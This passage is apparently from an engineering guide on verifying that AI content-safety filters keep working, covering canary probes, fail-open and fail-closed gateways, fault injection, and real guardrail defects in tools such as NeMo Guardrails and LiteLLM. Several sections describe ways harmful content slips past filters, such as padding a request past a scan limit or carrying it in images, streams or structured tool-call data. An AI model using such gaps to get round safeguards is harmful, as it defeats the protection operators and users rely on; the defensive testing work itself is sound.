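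A busy filter is far outside that range. For safety functions with frequent demands, IEC 61508 gives credit for automatic self-tests only if they run at least 100 times as often as the demands, a requirement that exida's *Properly Assessing Diagnostic Credit in Safety Instrumented Functions* calls excessive. The small filter with a harmful request every two and a half days would meet it with a probe every 36 minutes. The filter with one harmful request a second would need 100 probes a second. For that filter, no realistic canary probe can find the failure before the next harmful request, so probing can only limit how many get through.

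Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee reach a similar limit for industrial equipment in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions* (2025). In one of their cases, a valve that has to open 20 times a year would need about 359 tests a year, which they consider unrealistic, partly because testing wears the valve out. They suggest also counting successful responses to real demands as tests. Software doesn't wear out, but the suggestion still applies, since blocking a real attack shows that a replica was working at that moment.

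The proof test literature also shows the limits of running a partial test very often. In a made-up example from HSE, a valve has 0.016 dangerous failures a year and gets a full test every four years, so it is unavailable 3.2% of the time. Adding a partial test every three months, which detects the faults behind 0.009 of those failures, cuts this to 1.5%. Running the partial test every hour would only cut it to 1.4%, because the remaining faults can still go undetected for up to four years.

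A canary probe that covers one family of rules can miss failures in the others, however often it runs. Suppose a filter has one failure a year, the probe can detect 60% of such failures, and only a quarterly evaluation finds the rest. A failure the probe misses lasts half a quarter on average, so these failures leave part of the filter broken for 0.4 × 0.25 / 2, or 5%, of the time. Adding a known-bad request for another family would help more than running the probe more often.

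If the plant keeps running during repairs, Lundteigen and Rausand also add λ times the average repair time. In their example of a subsea oil well valve that is tested every six months and takes a month to repair, the valve is unavailable about 1.8% of the time because of hidden failures and 0.6% because of repairs. For a filter probed every minute, repairs can account for most of the downtime. If someone needs an hour after the alarm to restore the rules, each failure lasts 62.5 minutes on average, and halving the probe interval would save 75 seconds.

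## What to do when a canary probe gets through

When a canary probe gets through, the operator can restart the affected replica, take it out of service, refuse the traffic that the filter guards, or switch that traffic to a simpler backup filter. Only a restart can repair the fault, but the other options limit the harm while someone finds the cause.

| Fault | Restart | Take out of service | Refuse traffic | Backup filter |
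|---|---|---|---|---|
| One replica's process is stuck | **repairs it** | limits harm cheaply | limits harm, but turns everyone away | limits harm |
| One replica has lost its rules and the database works | **repairs it** | limits harm cheaply | limits harm, but turns everyone away | limits harm |
| The database rejects every replica's login | no help, and may delete old rules | leaves no filter | limits harm | limits harm if it has its own rules |
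| A faulty rule file has reached every replica | loads the same file again | leaves no filter | limits harm | limits harm if it doesn't read that file |
| The gateway no longer calls the filter | no effect | no effect | limits harm | works only if something calls it |

### Restarting through a liveness check

Kubernetes restarts replicas that fail a liveness check, so an operator might want to connect the canary to that check. Kubernetes web checks are GET requests that use only the status code of the response, so they can't send a chat message and read the verdict. The developer would have to add an address, say `/selftest`, where the filter runs a known-bad text through its own `check()` function and returns 500 if the verdict is "allow". With the default settings, three failures ten seconds apart would then trigger a restart.

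In the constructed filter whose database login has failed, the new process starts with an empty cache, tries the old password and is rejected again. It soon fails the liveness check and restarts, and this repeats until someone corrects the password. All twelve replicas go through this loop at about the same time, so the filter alternates between running without rules and not running at all.

The Kubernetes documentation warns that a liveness check must indicate a failure the application can't recover from, such as a deadlock, and that a badly designed check can cause cascading failures. *Liveness Probes are Dangerous*, based on internal documentation at the retailer Zalando, describes a liveness check that depends on an external database as the worst case. The `/selftest` address never contacts the database, but its result depends on whether the last refresh worked, so a database fault can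 still restart every replica.

A restart can also turn a minor fault into a complete failure. If the filter has kept its old rules after the password change, a canary with a daily marker gets through even though 140 rules still work. Restarting the filter in response would leave it with no rules.

Automatic replacement can also hide an outage from the people on call. Cloudsoft describes an application whose health check needed an answer from its database. Under heavy load the database slowed, the check timed out, and the platform removed and replaced the application's servers. With no servers running, database load fell to zero, the new servers passed their checks, and the cycle began again. Each outage lasted only a few minutes, too short to trigger the alarm, which was set to go off after fifteen.

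For an application that can't work without a back-end service, the Kubernetes documentation suggests that the liveness check cover only the application and the readiness check cover the back end too. It also describes a common shortcut in which both checks use the same address, but the liveness check tolerates more failures. If an operator adds a known-bad request to the check at that shared address, intending only to stop traffic to a broken replica, Kubernetes will also restart the replica once it has failed enough times.

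Restarting is the right response when the process itself is stuck. For example, the thread that refreshes the rules may be waiting for a lock that another thread will never release. It raises no error and never tries again, but a new process would start with a new thread. A liveness check can detect this without reacting to a rejected login:

```
live():
    if now() - last_attempt_ended > 15 minutes:
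        return 500
    return 200
```

The refresh records `last_attempt_ended` whether it succeeds or fails. If the login is rejected, the attempt ends with an error, so the timestamp stays recent and the process keeps running. If the thread gets stuck, the attempt never ends, and Kubernetes restarts the process after fifteen minutes.

If the cause is unclear, the operator can start one extra replica and send it the known-bad request directly. If the new replica blocks the request, a new process can evidently load working rules, so the operator can replace the old replicas one at a time. If it doesn't, restarting the others wouldn't help and might destroy the last good copy of the rules.

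### Taking replicas out of service

A readiness check suits a fault in a single replica. The process keeps running, so an engineer can still inspect its memory, and the other eleven replicas take over its work.

Routing around broken replicas stops working when many fail together. According to Envoy's *Panic threshold*, the open-source proxy by default ignores health results when fewer than half of a service's hosts are available. It then sends requests either to all hosts or to none, depending on its configuration. If it is set to use all hosts and five of twelve replicas are broken, every request still goes to a working one. With seven broken, Envoy spreads requests over all twelve, and 58% go to replicas without rules. For a filter, sending requests to no hosts is usually better, provided the caller blocks when it receives the resulting error.

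Removing the whole filter is safe only if its caller fails closed. If the caller fails open, removing an empty filter changes nothing, because harmful requests get through either way. In that case, removing a filter that has lost only one of its ten rule families makes things worse, because the other nine stop working too.

Operators can't assume that callers fail closed. Grafana's *Set up guards* describes checks that an application requests before each call to a model. The setting `hooks.failOpen` is true by default, so the application calls the model anyway if the guard service is unreachable.

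By default, Fiddler lets requests through if its detector crashes or times out, but the LiteLLM gateway blocks them if it can't reach Fiddler. With these defaults, shutting down a Fiddler server with a failed detector is safer than leaving it running. Setting `failure_mode` to `closed` makes Fiddler block requests when its detector fails.

According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, Azure OpenAI also completes requests without filtering when the content filter is down or too slow. The response has status 200, but its `content_filter_results` field contains an error with the message "The contents are not filtered". Microsoft advises developers to check for that error, and an application can fail closed by discarding any answer that comes with it. This works best when the application receives the whole answer before showing any of it.

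Some software has the safer default of denying requests when it can't check them. Envoy, for example, can send each request to an outside service for approval (*External Authorization*). If that service is unavailable, Envoy denies the request unless the operator has set `failure_mode_allow` to true.

None of these settings helps while the constructed filter answers "allow" from an empty list. The developer can fix this with two lines at the start of `check()`:

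```
    if rules == []:
        return error(503)               # no verdict
```

The filter then admits that it can't judge the request, and the caller's setting takes effect.

### Refusing traffic or letting it through

Whether to refuse traffic depends on how much harm one request can do and how much damage an outage does. An operator who knows how rare harmful requests are can roughly compare the two. For the filter that receives one harmful request in 50,000, refusing everything turns away about 50,000 ordinary requests for each harmful one it stops. That is worthwhile only if letting one harmful request through is worse than refusing 50,000 ordinary ones. For the busy filter, where 0.5% of requests are harmful, the figure is 199. If the model itself would decline nine out of ten harmful requests, both figures are ten times higher.

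Refusing 50,000 requests clearly does more harm than letting through insults aimed at a shop's chatbot, but clearly less than letting through detailed help with a biological weapon. Many filters handle both, so the operator should base the decision on the worst category that the broken part of the filter was supposed to stop.

An outage also does certain and immediate damage, while an hour without filtering may do no harm. In December 2025, a fault in the module that evaluates firewall rules at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for other companies' websites, caused an outage that took about 25 minutes to resolve. Customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic were served errors. Cloudflare (2025) now plans for its systems to respond to a corrupt configuration file by falling back to a known good state or passing traffic without scoring it, instead of returning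 errors. Some services will probably let customers choose between failing open and failing closed.

The case for failing closed is stronger when someone is trying to get past the filter, because attackers who notice that it is down will send more harmful requests than usual, and some may be able to cause the failure themselves. By default, Fiddler scans only the first 50,000 characters of a request's messages and lets the rest through, so a user could put a secret after 50,000 characters of padding. With `failure_mode` set to `closed`, Fiddler blocks such a request. But when a filter fails closed, anyone who can crash it can shut down the whole service.

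*Implementing AI Guardrails*, a guide by Bhavsar published by the monitoring company Splunk, recommends deciding before an outage how each check should fail. Safety-critical checks should fail closed, and minor ones, such as checks on tone, should fail open. That is sensible, but the guide's rules for slow checks can conflict. It recommends failing closed when a safety check times out, and failing open when a check takes longer than 200 milliseconds. A slow safety check could fall under either rule, so the operator should set a single deadline for each check and one outcome for missing it.

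The operator can limit disruption by refusing only the affected traffic. If only the probe for uploaded files gets through, the operator can disable uploads and leave the chat running. The same approach works for a single entry point or customer type. It doesn't work for a category of harm, such as weapons, because the operator would need the broken filter to identify those requests.

### Switching to a backup filter

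The best backup is often the filter's own last good set of rules. Cloudflare calls this "fail stale". Since finishing its repairs in 2026, it has used this approach where possible before choosing whether to fail open or closed. Grafana does something similar when removing sensitive text from conversations before storing them. If it can't load the current redaction rules, it keeps applying the last ones it loaded, and if it has none, it refuses to store the data. But old rules don't help against an attack in progress that the new rule was meant to stop.

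A separate backup filter can be much simpler than the main one. Bhavsar estimates that pattern matching and simple rules each take under 5 milliseconds, compared with 25 to 150 milliseconds for a small language model acting as a judge. A list of a few hundred patterns inside the gateway's program needs no database login or second service. It will miss reworded attacks that a trained classifier would catch, so it is better suited to covering an outage of an hour than one of a month.

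A backup filter must not share the fault of the filter it replaces. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) describes an incident that began when a change to database permissions doubled the size of a file used to recognise bots. The file exceeded a size limit, and the software that routes Cloudflare's traffic failed. During the outage, engineers switched two services to an older version of that software, which reduced the impact. The older version had the same problem, but instead of returning errors it gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots would have turned away many real visitors.

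A backup that handles no traffic can also break months before anyone uses it, so it needs its own known-bad request, chosen to match one of its simple patterns, and its own benign control.

### From the alarm to the repair

Suppose the constructed filter empties its cache at 14:05. A canary probe runs once a minute, thirty seconds past the minute, and the alarm goes off at 14:07:30 after three misses. The response could go like this:

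1. Send a different known-bad request from the same rule family, one from another family, and the benign control. If the filter blocks both harmful requests and allows the control, the fault may affect only one rule. If it allows all three, the fault is general.
2. Find the last successful probe, here at 14:04:30. The period to investigate starts then, not at the first miss or at the alarm.
3. Limit the harm, by removing a single broken replica or by switching to the backup or refusing traffic if the fault is general.
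4. Save the logs, the rule count and the loaded version, because a restart may erase them. Then repair the cause, which here means giving the filter the new password.
5. Send the known-bad requests to every replica and along every route. Restore normal traffic only when the filter blocks them all.
6. Run the unfiltered requests and answers from the affected period through the repaired filter, and have people read whatever it flags.
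7. Add a probe for the fault. In this example, a regular login with the filter's own password would have failed at 14:02, three minutes before the filter lost its rules.

The last success in step 2 has to come from the same request, route and replica as the miss. If the probe rotates requests, that success may be many hours old. If routing is random, a recent success may have come from a different replica that was still working. In either case, the time of the first failed refresh in the filter's log may be a better starting point.

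One blocked probe after the repair isn't enough to end the incident. In Cloudflare's November outage, a database query produced a new file every five minutes. At first only some of the database servers had the permission change, so some files were good and others bad, and the network kept recovering and failing again. A restart that happened to load a good file would have seemed to fix the problem. The engineers stopped the production of new files, tested an old one, distributed it and then restarted the software. For a filter that refreshes every five minutes, the operator should wait for at least two successful refreshes before closing the incident.

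Restoring traffic can cause new problems. After Cloudflare restored the old file, a backlog of login attempts slowed its dashboard for most of an hour. A similar rush could push a newly repaired filter past its time limit, and if the caller fails open, harmful requests would get through again. Letting users back in gradually avoids the rush.

Step 6 needs stored traffic. Microsoft doesn't store prompts or answers for content filtering, so an Azure customer who wants to check them later should keep a log. Anthropic could review eleven months of contractor conversations because it still had them. The amount of work depends mainly on how quickly the operator limits the harm. At 200 requests a second, a failure lasts 62.5 minutes on average, including an hour of repair, and leaves 750,000 requests to check. If the alarm automatically switches traffic to a backup or refuses it, the averages drop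 to 150 seconds and 30,000 requests.

False alarms also trigger automatic responses, and a set of nine probes may cause one every two or three months. Switching to a backup needlessly at that rate is tolerable, but shutting down may not be, so the program could wait until the filter misses a second known-bad request before refusing traffic. A central program that receives the results for all replicas should make the decision, because a Kubernetes liveness check tests each container separately and can't distinguish one broken replica from twelve. *Health Checks and Readiness* quotes similar advice from Amazon, whose teams tend to limit fast load balancer checks to the server itself and leave dependency failures to central systems that react more carefully.

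Responders also need to be able to reach their own tools during an incident. Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own products, so a large outage can lock out the engineers who have to fix it. It has now built backup login routes for 18 important services, and more than 200 staff practised using them in April 2026. A filter's operator could have the same problem if the gateway is refusing traffic and the switch to make it stop is on a page behind that gateway.

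### Noticing that the prober has stopped

If the prober (the program that sends the probes) crashes, it reports no misses, so a dashboard that counts misses shows zero. An alarm that goes off when the last successful check is too old can reveal the crash, but only while the monitoring system that runs the alarm is working and can send messages. If the prober shares a server or network with that system, one fault can stop both.

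PromLabs' *End-to-End Watchdog Alerts*, from a training course on the monitoring system Prometheus, describes a heartbeat that avoids this problem. Prometheus evaluates an alert whose condition is always true, and its companion program Alertmanager sends the alert every few minutes to an outside service, which notifies the operator when the messages stop. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the handle that stops a train when the driver lets go.

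The example in that course uses the constant 1 as its condition, so it would keep sending messages after the prober had died. An operator can tie the heartbeat to the canary instead:

```
- alert: CanaryHeartbeat
  expr: time() - canary_last_pass_seconds < 180
```

This alert stays active only while the last pass is less than three minutes old. It stops if the prober crashes, its account expires, the filter breaks or Prometheus fails. Sanctum's canary timed out about 96 times without an alarm reaching anyone. A similar heartbeat, with a limit suited to the canary's ten-minute interval, would have stopped within the first hour, and its absence would have triggered a notification to the team by another route.

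Prometheus' *Alerting* recommends a time limit that allows at least two full runs of a scheduled job, such as 10 hours for a job that starts every four hours and takes one hour. By the same arithmetic, a probe that runs every minute and takes up to 20 seconds needs at least 160 seconds, so 180 is reasonable. If Alertmanager repeats the message every five minutes and the outside service waits one extra minute, the operator gets a notification within nine minutes of the last pass.

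The outside service should run on another company's network and use a different channel from the ordinary alarms, such as telephone if those arrive by chat. Otherwise an expired chat login could block both the canary's alarm and the warning that the canary has stopped running.

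## Testing the canary by breaking the filter

An operator has no evidence that a canary probe can fail until it has failed. Sanctum's canary timed out about 96 times without an alarm reaching anyone, and Jeon's release gate reported a pass for two weeks while some of its checks never ran. Introducing a deliberate fault on the first day would probably have exposed both mistakes.

Fault injection tests a canary probe by breaking the filter on purpose and checking that the alarm goes off. Engineers use this method rather than wait for real failures. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of faults in the messages between AI agents, points out that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for in a live system.

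### Mutation testing

Programmers check their tests in a similar way, called mutation testing. They make many copies of a program, each with one small fault, and run the tests on every copy. If a faulty copy, or mutant, passes all the tests, then the tests don't catch that fault.

Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, give the condition that a set of tests has to meet. Let P be the program and Q any faulty version close to it. Unless Q gives the same result as P for every possible input, the tests must include an input x for which

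```
Q(x) ≠ P(x)
```

P is the constructed filter with its 140 rules, and Q is the same filter with an empty rule cache. The input x must be a request that one of the rules blocks.

Testing the canary only on slightly altered versions of the filter makes sense under two assumptions. The competent programmer hypothesis is that competent programmers write code that is correct or close to correct. The coupling effect is that tests that detect very simple faults also tend to detect more complicated ones. Both seem reasonable for a filter that worked yesterday, since the most likely cause of a failure today is one changed password, setting or file.

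Budd and colleagues proved a form of the coupling effect for decision tables, which list combinations of conditions and the actions to take for each. The proof requires each rule to lead to different actions, so that the output shows which rule applied. Without that requirement, they found two tables that gave the same results on eight test inputs but different results on a ninth, even though the eight inputs detected every simple mutant of the first table. A filter doesn't meet the requirement if all 140 of its rules lead to a plain "block", which is another reason to include the rule's name in the expected answer.

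*Testing Medical Rules Web Services in Practice* (2024) applied mutation to rules instead of program code. The researchers used eight kinds of change, such as altering a date or swapping a logical operator, and made one change at a time in every possible place. This produced 2,279 faulty versions of 113 medical rules.

An operator can test the example filter's canary more simply by deleting the 140 rules one at a time and sending the canary's requests to each version. This should take seconds, because the filter only matches patterns. A single fixed request detects at most one of the 140 deletions, while a rotation with one request per rule can detect them all. If two rules match the same request, the filter still blocks it after either one is deleted, and only the rule's name in the response would reveal the loss. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) treats each undetected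 mutant as a concrete goal for a new test. Here, the new test would be a request that only the deleted rule matches.

Tests of normal use are especially likely to miss a missing prohibition. In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) made faulty versions of ten systems in which several AI agents share the work. In 177 of these versions, an agent could use a tool that the original system forbade. One original system, for example, forbids the agent that answers common questions from changing seat bookings. Because the agents' behaviour varies, they ran each test three times and took the majority result. Three ordinary sets of tests (a developer's quick checks, a random sample and a set based on completing tasks) caught only 40% to 56% of the 177 faults.

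A fourth set of tests, which tried every forbidden action, caught all 177 versions, but this was guaranteed because a version counted only if one of these tests had exposed it. The ordinary tests' low scores are more informative. They fell to between 19% and 28% for versions that only deleted a restriction, because an agent seldom tries a forbidden action even when nothing forbids it.

### Security chaos engineering

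Chaos engineering injects faults into live systems. *Maximizing Error Injection Realism for Chaos Engineering with System Calls* (2020) lists its main principles: stating a hypothesis, basing faults on real events, experimenting in production, running experiments continuously and automatically, and keeping side effects small. Shortridge (2023), in *From Lemons to Peaches*, describes the security version as continual experimentation to verify that systems work as their owners believe.

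In an early example, engineers used an open-source tool called ChaoSlingr to misconfigure a network port. They expected their company to detect the change, block it and raise an alert immediately. According to Rinehart (2020), the firewall didn't detect and block the change on every instance, because one team's instances had an outdated security policy. No alert went off, and the logs recorded a successful audit of the change.

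A test environment built from the standard policy would probably have hidden that problem, which is a good reason to experiment in production. But *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) warns that production experiments can corrupt data, degrade the service and cost money. An experiment on a safety filter can also let real harmful requests through, so most of these faults belong in a test environment.

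If the canary sends a marker that has its own test rule, the operator can safely test the canary in production by deleting that rule from the live database. The other 140 rules still protect users, but the marker gets through and the alarm should reach whoever is on call. This tests everything from the database to that person's phone. Before deleting the rule, the operator has to make sure that a missed marker alone doesn't cause the system to refuse all traffic. *Resilient Microservices* (2025), a review of ways to recover from faults, recommends injecting faults to check that alerts and response plans work, starting with faults that affect very little and are easy to undo.

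### A fault-injection procedure

The test copy of the filter needs its own rule database and its own login. If it shared them with production, emptying the table or revoking the login would disable the real filter. It also needs a gateway and a test account, so that the outside canary can follow the same route as a user.

The copy can be small. NeMo Guardrails is NVIDIA's open-source toolkit for building safety filters, and Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes a setup that uses only built-in detectors and never calls a language model. A stand-in can also replace the chatbot's model.

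For each fault, the tester can follow these steps:

1. Write down the fault and the result expected from every check.
2. Run the system without faults and record the verdict, rule, score and policy version for the known-bad request and the benign control. If the canary already fails, fix that first.
3. Set a timer that undoes the fault after, say, 30 minutes, in case the tester loses the connection or forgets.
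4. Inject one fault at a random moment between two probes. Send a different harmful request by hand to confirm that the filter is really broken.
5. Record the result of every check, including those that still pass, and the time at which the alarm reaches a person.
6. Undo the fault. Confirm that every replica blocks the known-bad request and allows the control, that the alarm clears, and that the settings match those from step 2.

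The manual request in step 4 prevents a misleading result. If the tester empties the rule table but the filter still has its old rules in memory, the filter will still block and the canary should pass.

Breaking the filter at a random moment matters because the measured detection delay depends on how soon the next probe runs. With one probe a minute and an alarm after three misses, the delay formula gives an average of 150 seconds, and individual delays should fall between 120 and 180 seconds. A tester who always breaks the filter just after a probe would measure about 180 seconds every time.

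Some faults take time to have an effect, so the tester should record both when the fault is injected and when the filter stops blocking. Suppose the tester revokes the login at 14:02, the filter stops blocking when its cache empties at the 14:05 refresh, and the alarm goes off at 14:07:30. The alarm then comes five and a half minutes after the injection but two and a half minutes after the failure, and the formula applies only to the delay after the failure.

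Injecting one fault at a time shows which fault caused each result. *Fault Injection in OpenAPI Specifications for Evaluating Black-Box Testing Effectiveness* (2026) does this in its main test versions, then adds versions with several kinds of fault because real faults occur together. For a filter that keeps its old rules, the combination to test is a revoked login followed by a restart.

### Ten faults and four checks

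The table lists predictions of which checks would catch each of ten faults in the constructed service. The predictions come from reasoning about the service's design, not from measurements. The service has twelve replicas, a detector that scores one category of harm, and a gateway that fails open.

The health endpoint returns 200 whenever the process is running. The rule count check passes if every replica has at least one rule. The canary at the filter sends requests directly to each replica, while the canary from outside uses an ordinary web chat account. Both send a known-bad request and a control once a minute and raise the alarm after three misses in a row.

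| Fault, and how to inject it | Health endpoint | Rule count | Canary at the filter | Canary from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rule table: delete all its rows | missed | **caught** | **caught** | **caught** |
| Revoked login: change the password | missed | **caught** | **caught** | **caught** |
| Threshold no score can reach: set it to 1.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 | missed | missed | caught only if the request needs the detector | caught only if the request needs the detector |
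| Observe-only mode: make the gateway log verdicts without enforcing them | missed | missed | missed | **caught** |
| Timeout that fails open: delay verdicts beyond the gateway's time limit | missed | missed | missed if it waits longer than the gateway | **caught** |
| Bypass flag on one route: exempt the contractors' rating platform | missed | missed | missed | caught only from that platform |
| One missing rule family: delete its rules | missed | missed | caught only with a request from that family | caught only with a request from that family |
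| One broken replica: empty its cache | missed | **caught** | **caught** | caught after 31 hours on average |
| Filter that blocks everything: add an empty pattern | missed | missed | **caught** by the control | **caught** by the control |
| Stopped prober: end its process | missed | missed | missed without a heartbeat | missed without a heartbeat |

The health endpoint misses all ten faults because the process keeps running. The rule count catches only the three faults that empty a cache. When a tester adds an empty pattern, the count rises from 140 to 141. The new rule matches everything because every text contains the empty string. A blank line in a rule file could accidentally have the same effect.

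The 31-hour figure for a single broken replica comes from the formula for runs of misses. The gateway sends one request in twelve to that replica, so it takes an average of 12 + 144 + 1,728 = 1,884 probes to get three misses in a row.

The result for the revoked login assumes the first version of the code, which empties the cache after an error. If the filter instead keeps its old rules, all four checks correctly pass, because the filter still blocks. Programmers call a mutant that behaves exactly like the original an equivalent mutant and leave it out of the score. The tester should leave this one out too, but still run the combined test with a restart.

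When a canary misses a fault that it should have caught, *A Brief Survey on Oracle-based Test Adequacy Metrics* (2022) offers a helpful way to find the reason. A test detects a fault only if it runs the faulty part, the fault changes something inside the program, the change reaches the test's check, and the check is strict enough to reject it. Each condition can fail for a canary:

- A canary in the public web chat never runs the code that exempts the rating platform.
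- A revoked login doesn't change the rule cache if the filter keeps its old rules.
- The gateway may return a stored "block", so the filter's new "allow" never reaches the probe.
- The probe may accept any error as a block.

### Eighteen defects from real projects

Injected faults are guesses about what will go wrong. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026), a study of fault injection in cloud software, warns that a mutant can be useful for testing even if it doesn't represent the faults left in production software. Defects that developers have already found and repaired are a good source of more realistic faults to inject.

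Liao (2026), in *Monitor-Validity Failures*, confirmed 18 such defects in 11 groups of software projects, including LiteLLM and NeMo Guardrails. In each case the application kept working, but a safety check either never received the evidence it needed or found something and didn't trigger the intended action.

For every defect, Liao ran the same harmless marker, such as a made-up credential or the name of a forbidden tool, through the version just before the repair and the repaired version. A defect counted only if the older version missed the marker and the repaired version handled it correctly. Liao excluded versions that crashed or failed closed, since those failures aren't silent.

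Fourteen of the 18 defects affected enforcement. In five, the software failed to block, filter or rewrite content. In three, it let an agent continue when the agent should have stopped or handed over to a person. In the other six, a configured safety function, limit or rule update didn't take effect. One of the LiteLLM defects involved policy updates in memory, similar to a rule cache that never receives new rules. The four defects that didn't affect enforcement kept evidence from reaching a later evaluation, a safety prompt or a monitoring channel.

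Liao sorted the defects into four families by the first broken link between the evidence and the decision.

| Family | Defects | What goes wrong | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier | 5 | The evidence is attached to a part of the data that the check doesn't read | Put the marker only in that part |
| Adapter | 5 | The check finds the evidence, but its result doesn't lead to an action | Force a match and see whether the action follows |
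| Authority | 4 | Two fields describe the same event, and the check trusts the wrong one | Make the two fields disagree |
| Surface | 4 | A new kind of input or output bypasses the check | Put the marker only in the new kind |

The carrier family includes a defect in Invariant, which checks agents' behaviour against a policy. Invariant found a forbidden tool call nested inside a message but discarded the violation as not pending, because the pending label was attached only to the outer message. In the authority family, a check that trusts harmless-looking text can miss a tool call in the accompanying structured data. In the surface family, for example, images and streamed pieces of an answer never reach a check written for text messages.

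The NeMo Guardrails defect belongs to the adapter family. Its detector compared text with a list of forbidden patterns and returned a record with a field called `is_match`. For a forbidden text, the field was correctly set to true. But the developers hadn't supplied a function to turn this record into a decision, so NeMo had to use its default. NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.actions.output_mapping* documents that default, which amounts to this:

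```
if the result is true or false:    block if false
if the result is a number:         block if below 0.5
otherwise:                         allow
```

A record is neither a number nor a plain true or false, so NeMo allowed the text whether or not it matched. A detector that returned a plain "true" for a match would have been worse, because the default would have allowed forbidden text and blocked everything else.

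The repair added the missing function, which returns "blocked" when a pattern matches (NVIDIA, *nemoguardrails.library.regex.actions*). Liao's marker got through before the repair but not after.

NVIDIA later removed the default. According to NVIDIA's *Rail Outcomes*, built-in checks now have to return an explicit decision to allow, block or transform the text, and the software no longer infers one from a number or a true-or-false value. According to the same page, transformations such as removing a name don't apply to streamed answers. Operators should test for this limitation, because a canary that tests redaction only on complete answers would miss it.

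Other repairs in NeMo suggest further faults to inject. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 0.24.0, an endpoint that used to return a pass when the requested checks couldn't run now returns an error, and NeMo no longer counts unreadable responses from a content-safety model as successful checks. An older edition of the notes lists a defect in which NeMo skipped the "stop" instruction after checking an answer if the operator had turned on a certain error-reporting setting.

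Liao also compared the full test with simpler ones on five of the 18 defects. Ordinary functional tests passed in all five. Checking only whether the detector had seen the marker missed the defects in NeMo and in Haystack, a framework for building AI applications, because detection worked in both but the action didn't follow. A canary that looked for a match in the filter's log would have reported success for the NeMo defect.

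The sample doesn't measure how common such defects are, because Liao chose cases that were feasible to reproduce and gave the same result every time. A random batch of 55 merged code changes yielded no confirmed cases. A later review of 300 recent proposals, 186 of them merged, yielded one, with three still under investigation. Both searches could find only defects that somebody had already noticed and tried to fix.

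None of the 18 cases shows that the check worked in an earlier version. Some of the checks may have been broken from the start, so an operator should test whether the filter works at launch as well as testing for later changes.

### Putting the marker only on the path under test

The marker must appear only on the path under test, because another path may catch it and hide the fault. If an operator is testing whether the filter reads uploaded files, but puts the marker in the file, the file's name and the accompanying message, the filter blocks the message and the canary passes even if nothing reads the file. As Liao points out, a generic attack prompt that fills every field can pass on both the faulty and the repaired version.

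A better test request contains the marker once:

```
message      "Please summarise the attached file."
file name    notes.pdf
file text    "QZRVKMTW"
```

If the filter blocks this request but allows a matched benign control, it has almost certainly read the file.

The rule also applies when a system has several filters. If one filter checks requests and another checks answers, the first may block a harmful question before the second has an answer to check. In the test environment, the tester can switch off the first filter, plant a harmful answer and see whether the second blocks it. In production, where switching off a filter would be unsafe, the canary needs either a marker that only the answer filter recognises or a response that names the filter that blocked it.

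### Reporting the results and accepting the canary

A single detection rate can be misleading. If a tester empties the rule table 27 times and sets a bypass flag three times, a canary that catches every empty table but no bypass flag scores 90%. The report should give the number of trials and catches for each class of fault, along with the average and longest delays and the number of false alarms.

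Even a perfect score leaves considerable uncertainty about the canary's detection rate. If the canary detects a share d of faults and the trials are independent, it catches all n faults with probability dⁿ. For 30 trials, this probability is 5% when d is about 0.905, so catching all 30 supports a detection rate of only about 90% or more at 95% confidence, and only for faults like those injected. Supporting a detection rate of at least 95% at the same confidence takes 59 catches without a miss.

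If the 30 trials cover ten classes with three trials each, the evidence for any one class is much weaker. Three catches in three trials support only the claim that the catch rate is at least about 37%. Repeating exactly the same fault adds little information, so the tester should vary the replica, the rule family, the load and the moment of injection.

Measuring the false alarm rate requires a long run without injected faults. If no false alarm occurs in 30 days, the true rate could still be as high as one every ten days, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that the rate is no higher than one every 30 days, an operator needs about 90 days without a false alarm.

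For a canary that runs once a minute and raises the alarm after three misses, reasonable acceptance criteria would be:

- The canary catches every class of fault that it is meant to cover, in at least three varied trials per class.
- The alarm reaches the person on call within 230 seconds of the failure. This allows 180 seconds for three misses, 20 for a timeout and 30 for the message.
- The benign control catches a filter that blocks everything, and a missing heartbeat produces a notification when the prober stops.
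- The canary causes no false alarms in 30 days of normal running.
- After every repair, the canary passes again without anyone changing its settings.

A canary that misses one class can still be worth using. The operator can add a probe for that class, rely on another check, or accept the gap and record it in the coverage table. The gap does the most damage when people believe the canary covers it. These criteria apply to faults that stop all or part of the filter, while a gradual loss of accuracy needs a different kind of test.

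### When to repeat the tests

The operator should run the full set of faults before the filter launches and after any major change to the filter, the gateway, the prober or the alarm rules. For smaller changes, it is usually enough to run the faults closest to the change. For example, a new password calls for the revoked-login test, and a new entry point needs its own marker test.

Software updates deserve particular attention because they often change message formats, streams and the code that connects components, which is where Liao's defects were. A team can automate these marker tests and run them on every new version before release. Deleting the marker's rule in production is quick enough to do every month, and it also shows whether the on-call phone number is still correct.

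If the canary misses a real failure, the tester should reproduce the fault before changing anything, to confirm that the canary still misses it. The team can then add a probe and inject the fault again. If the new probe catches it, the team adds the fault to the regular set.

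## Filters that weaken instead of stopping

A filter can lose almost half its coverage without failing a canary probe, because the most blatant request is usually the last one it stops blocking. Suppose a detector scores requests from 0 to 1 and the filter blocks everything at 0.50 or above. An operator scores ten typical harmful requests and five harmless ones, and picks the highest-scoring harmful one as the known-bad request. An update to the detector then lowers every score by 0.20.

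| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Known-bad request | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Nine other harmful requests | 0.91, 0.84, 0.76, 0.71, 0.66, 0.62, 0.58, 0.54, 0.41 | 0.71, 0.64, 0.56, 0.51, 0.46, 0.42, 0.38, 0.34, 0.21 |
| Five harmless requests | 0.45, 0.38, 0.30, 0.25, 0.22 | 0.25, 0.18, 0.10, 0.05, 0.02 |
| Harmful requests blocked | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

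The canary probe passes before and after the update, and so does its benign control. An operator who records how far the known-bad request scores above the threshold would notice the drop in its score, but would miss an update that lowers only the scores of subtler requests.

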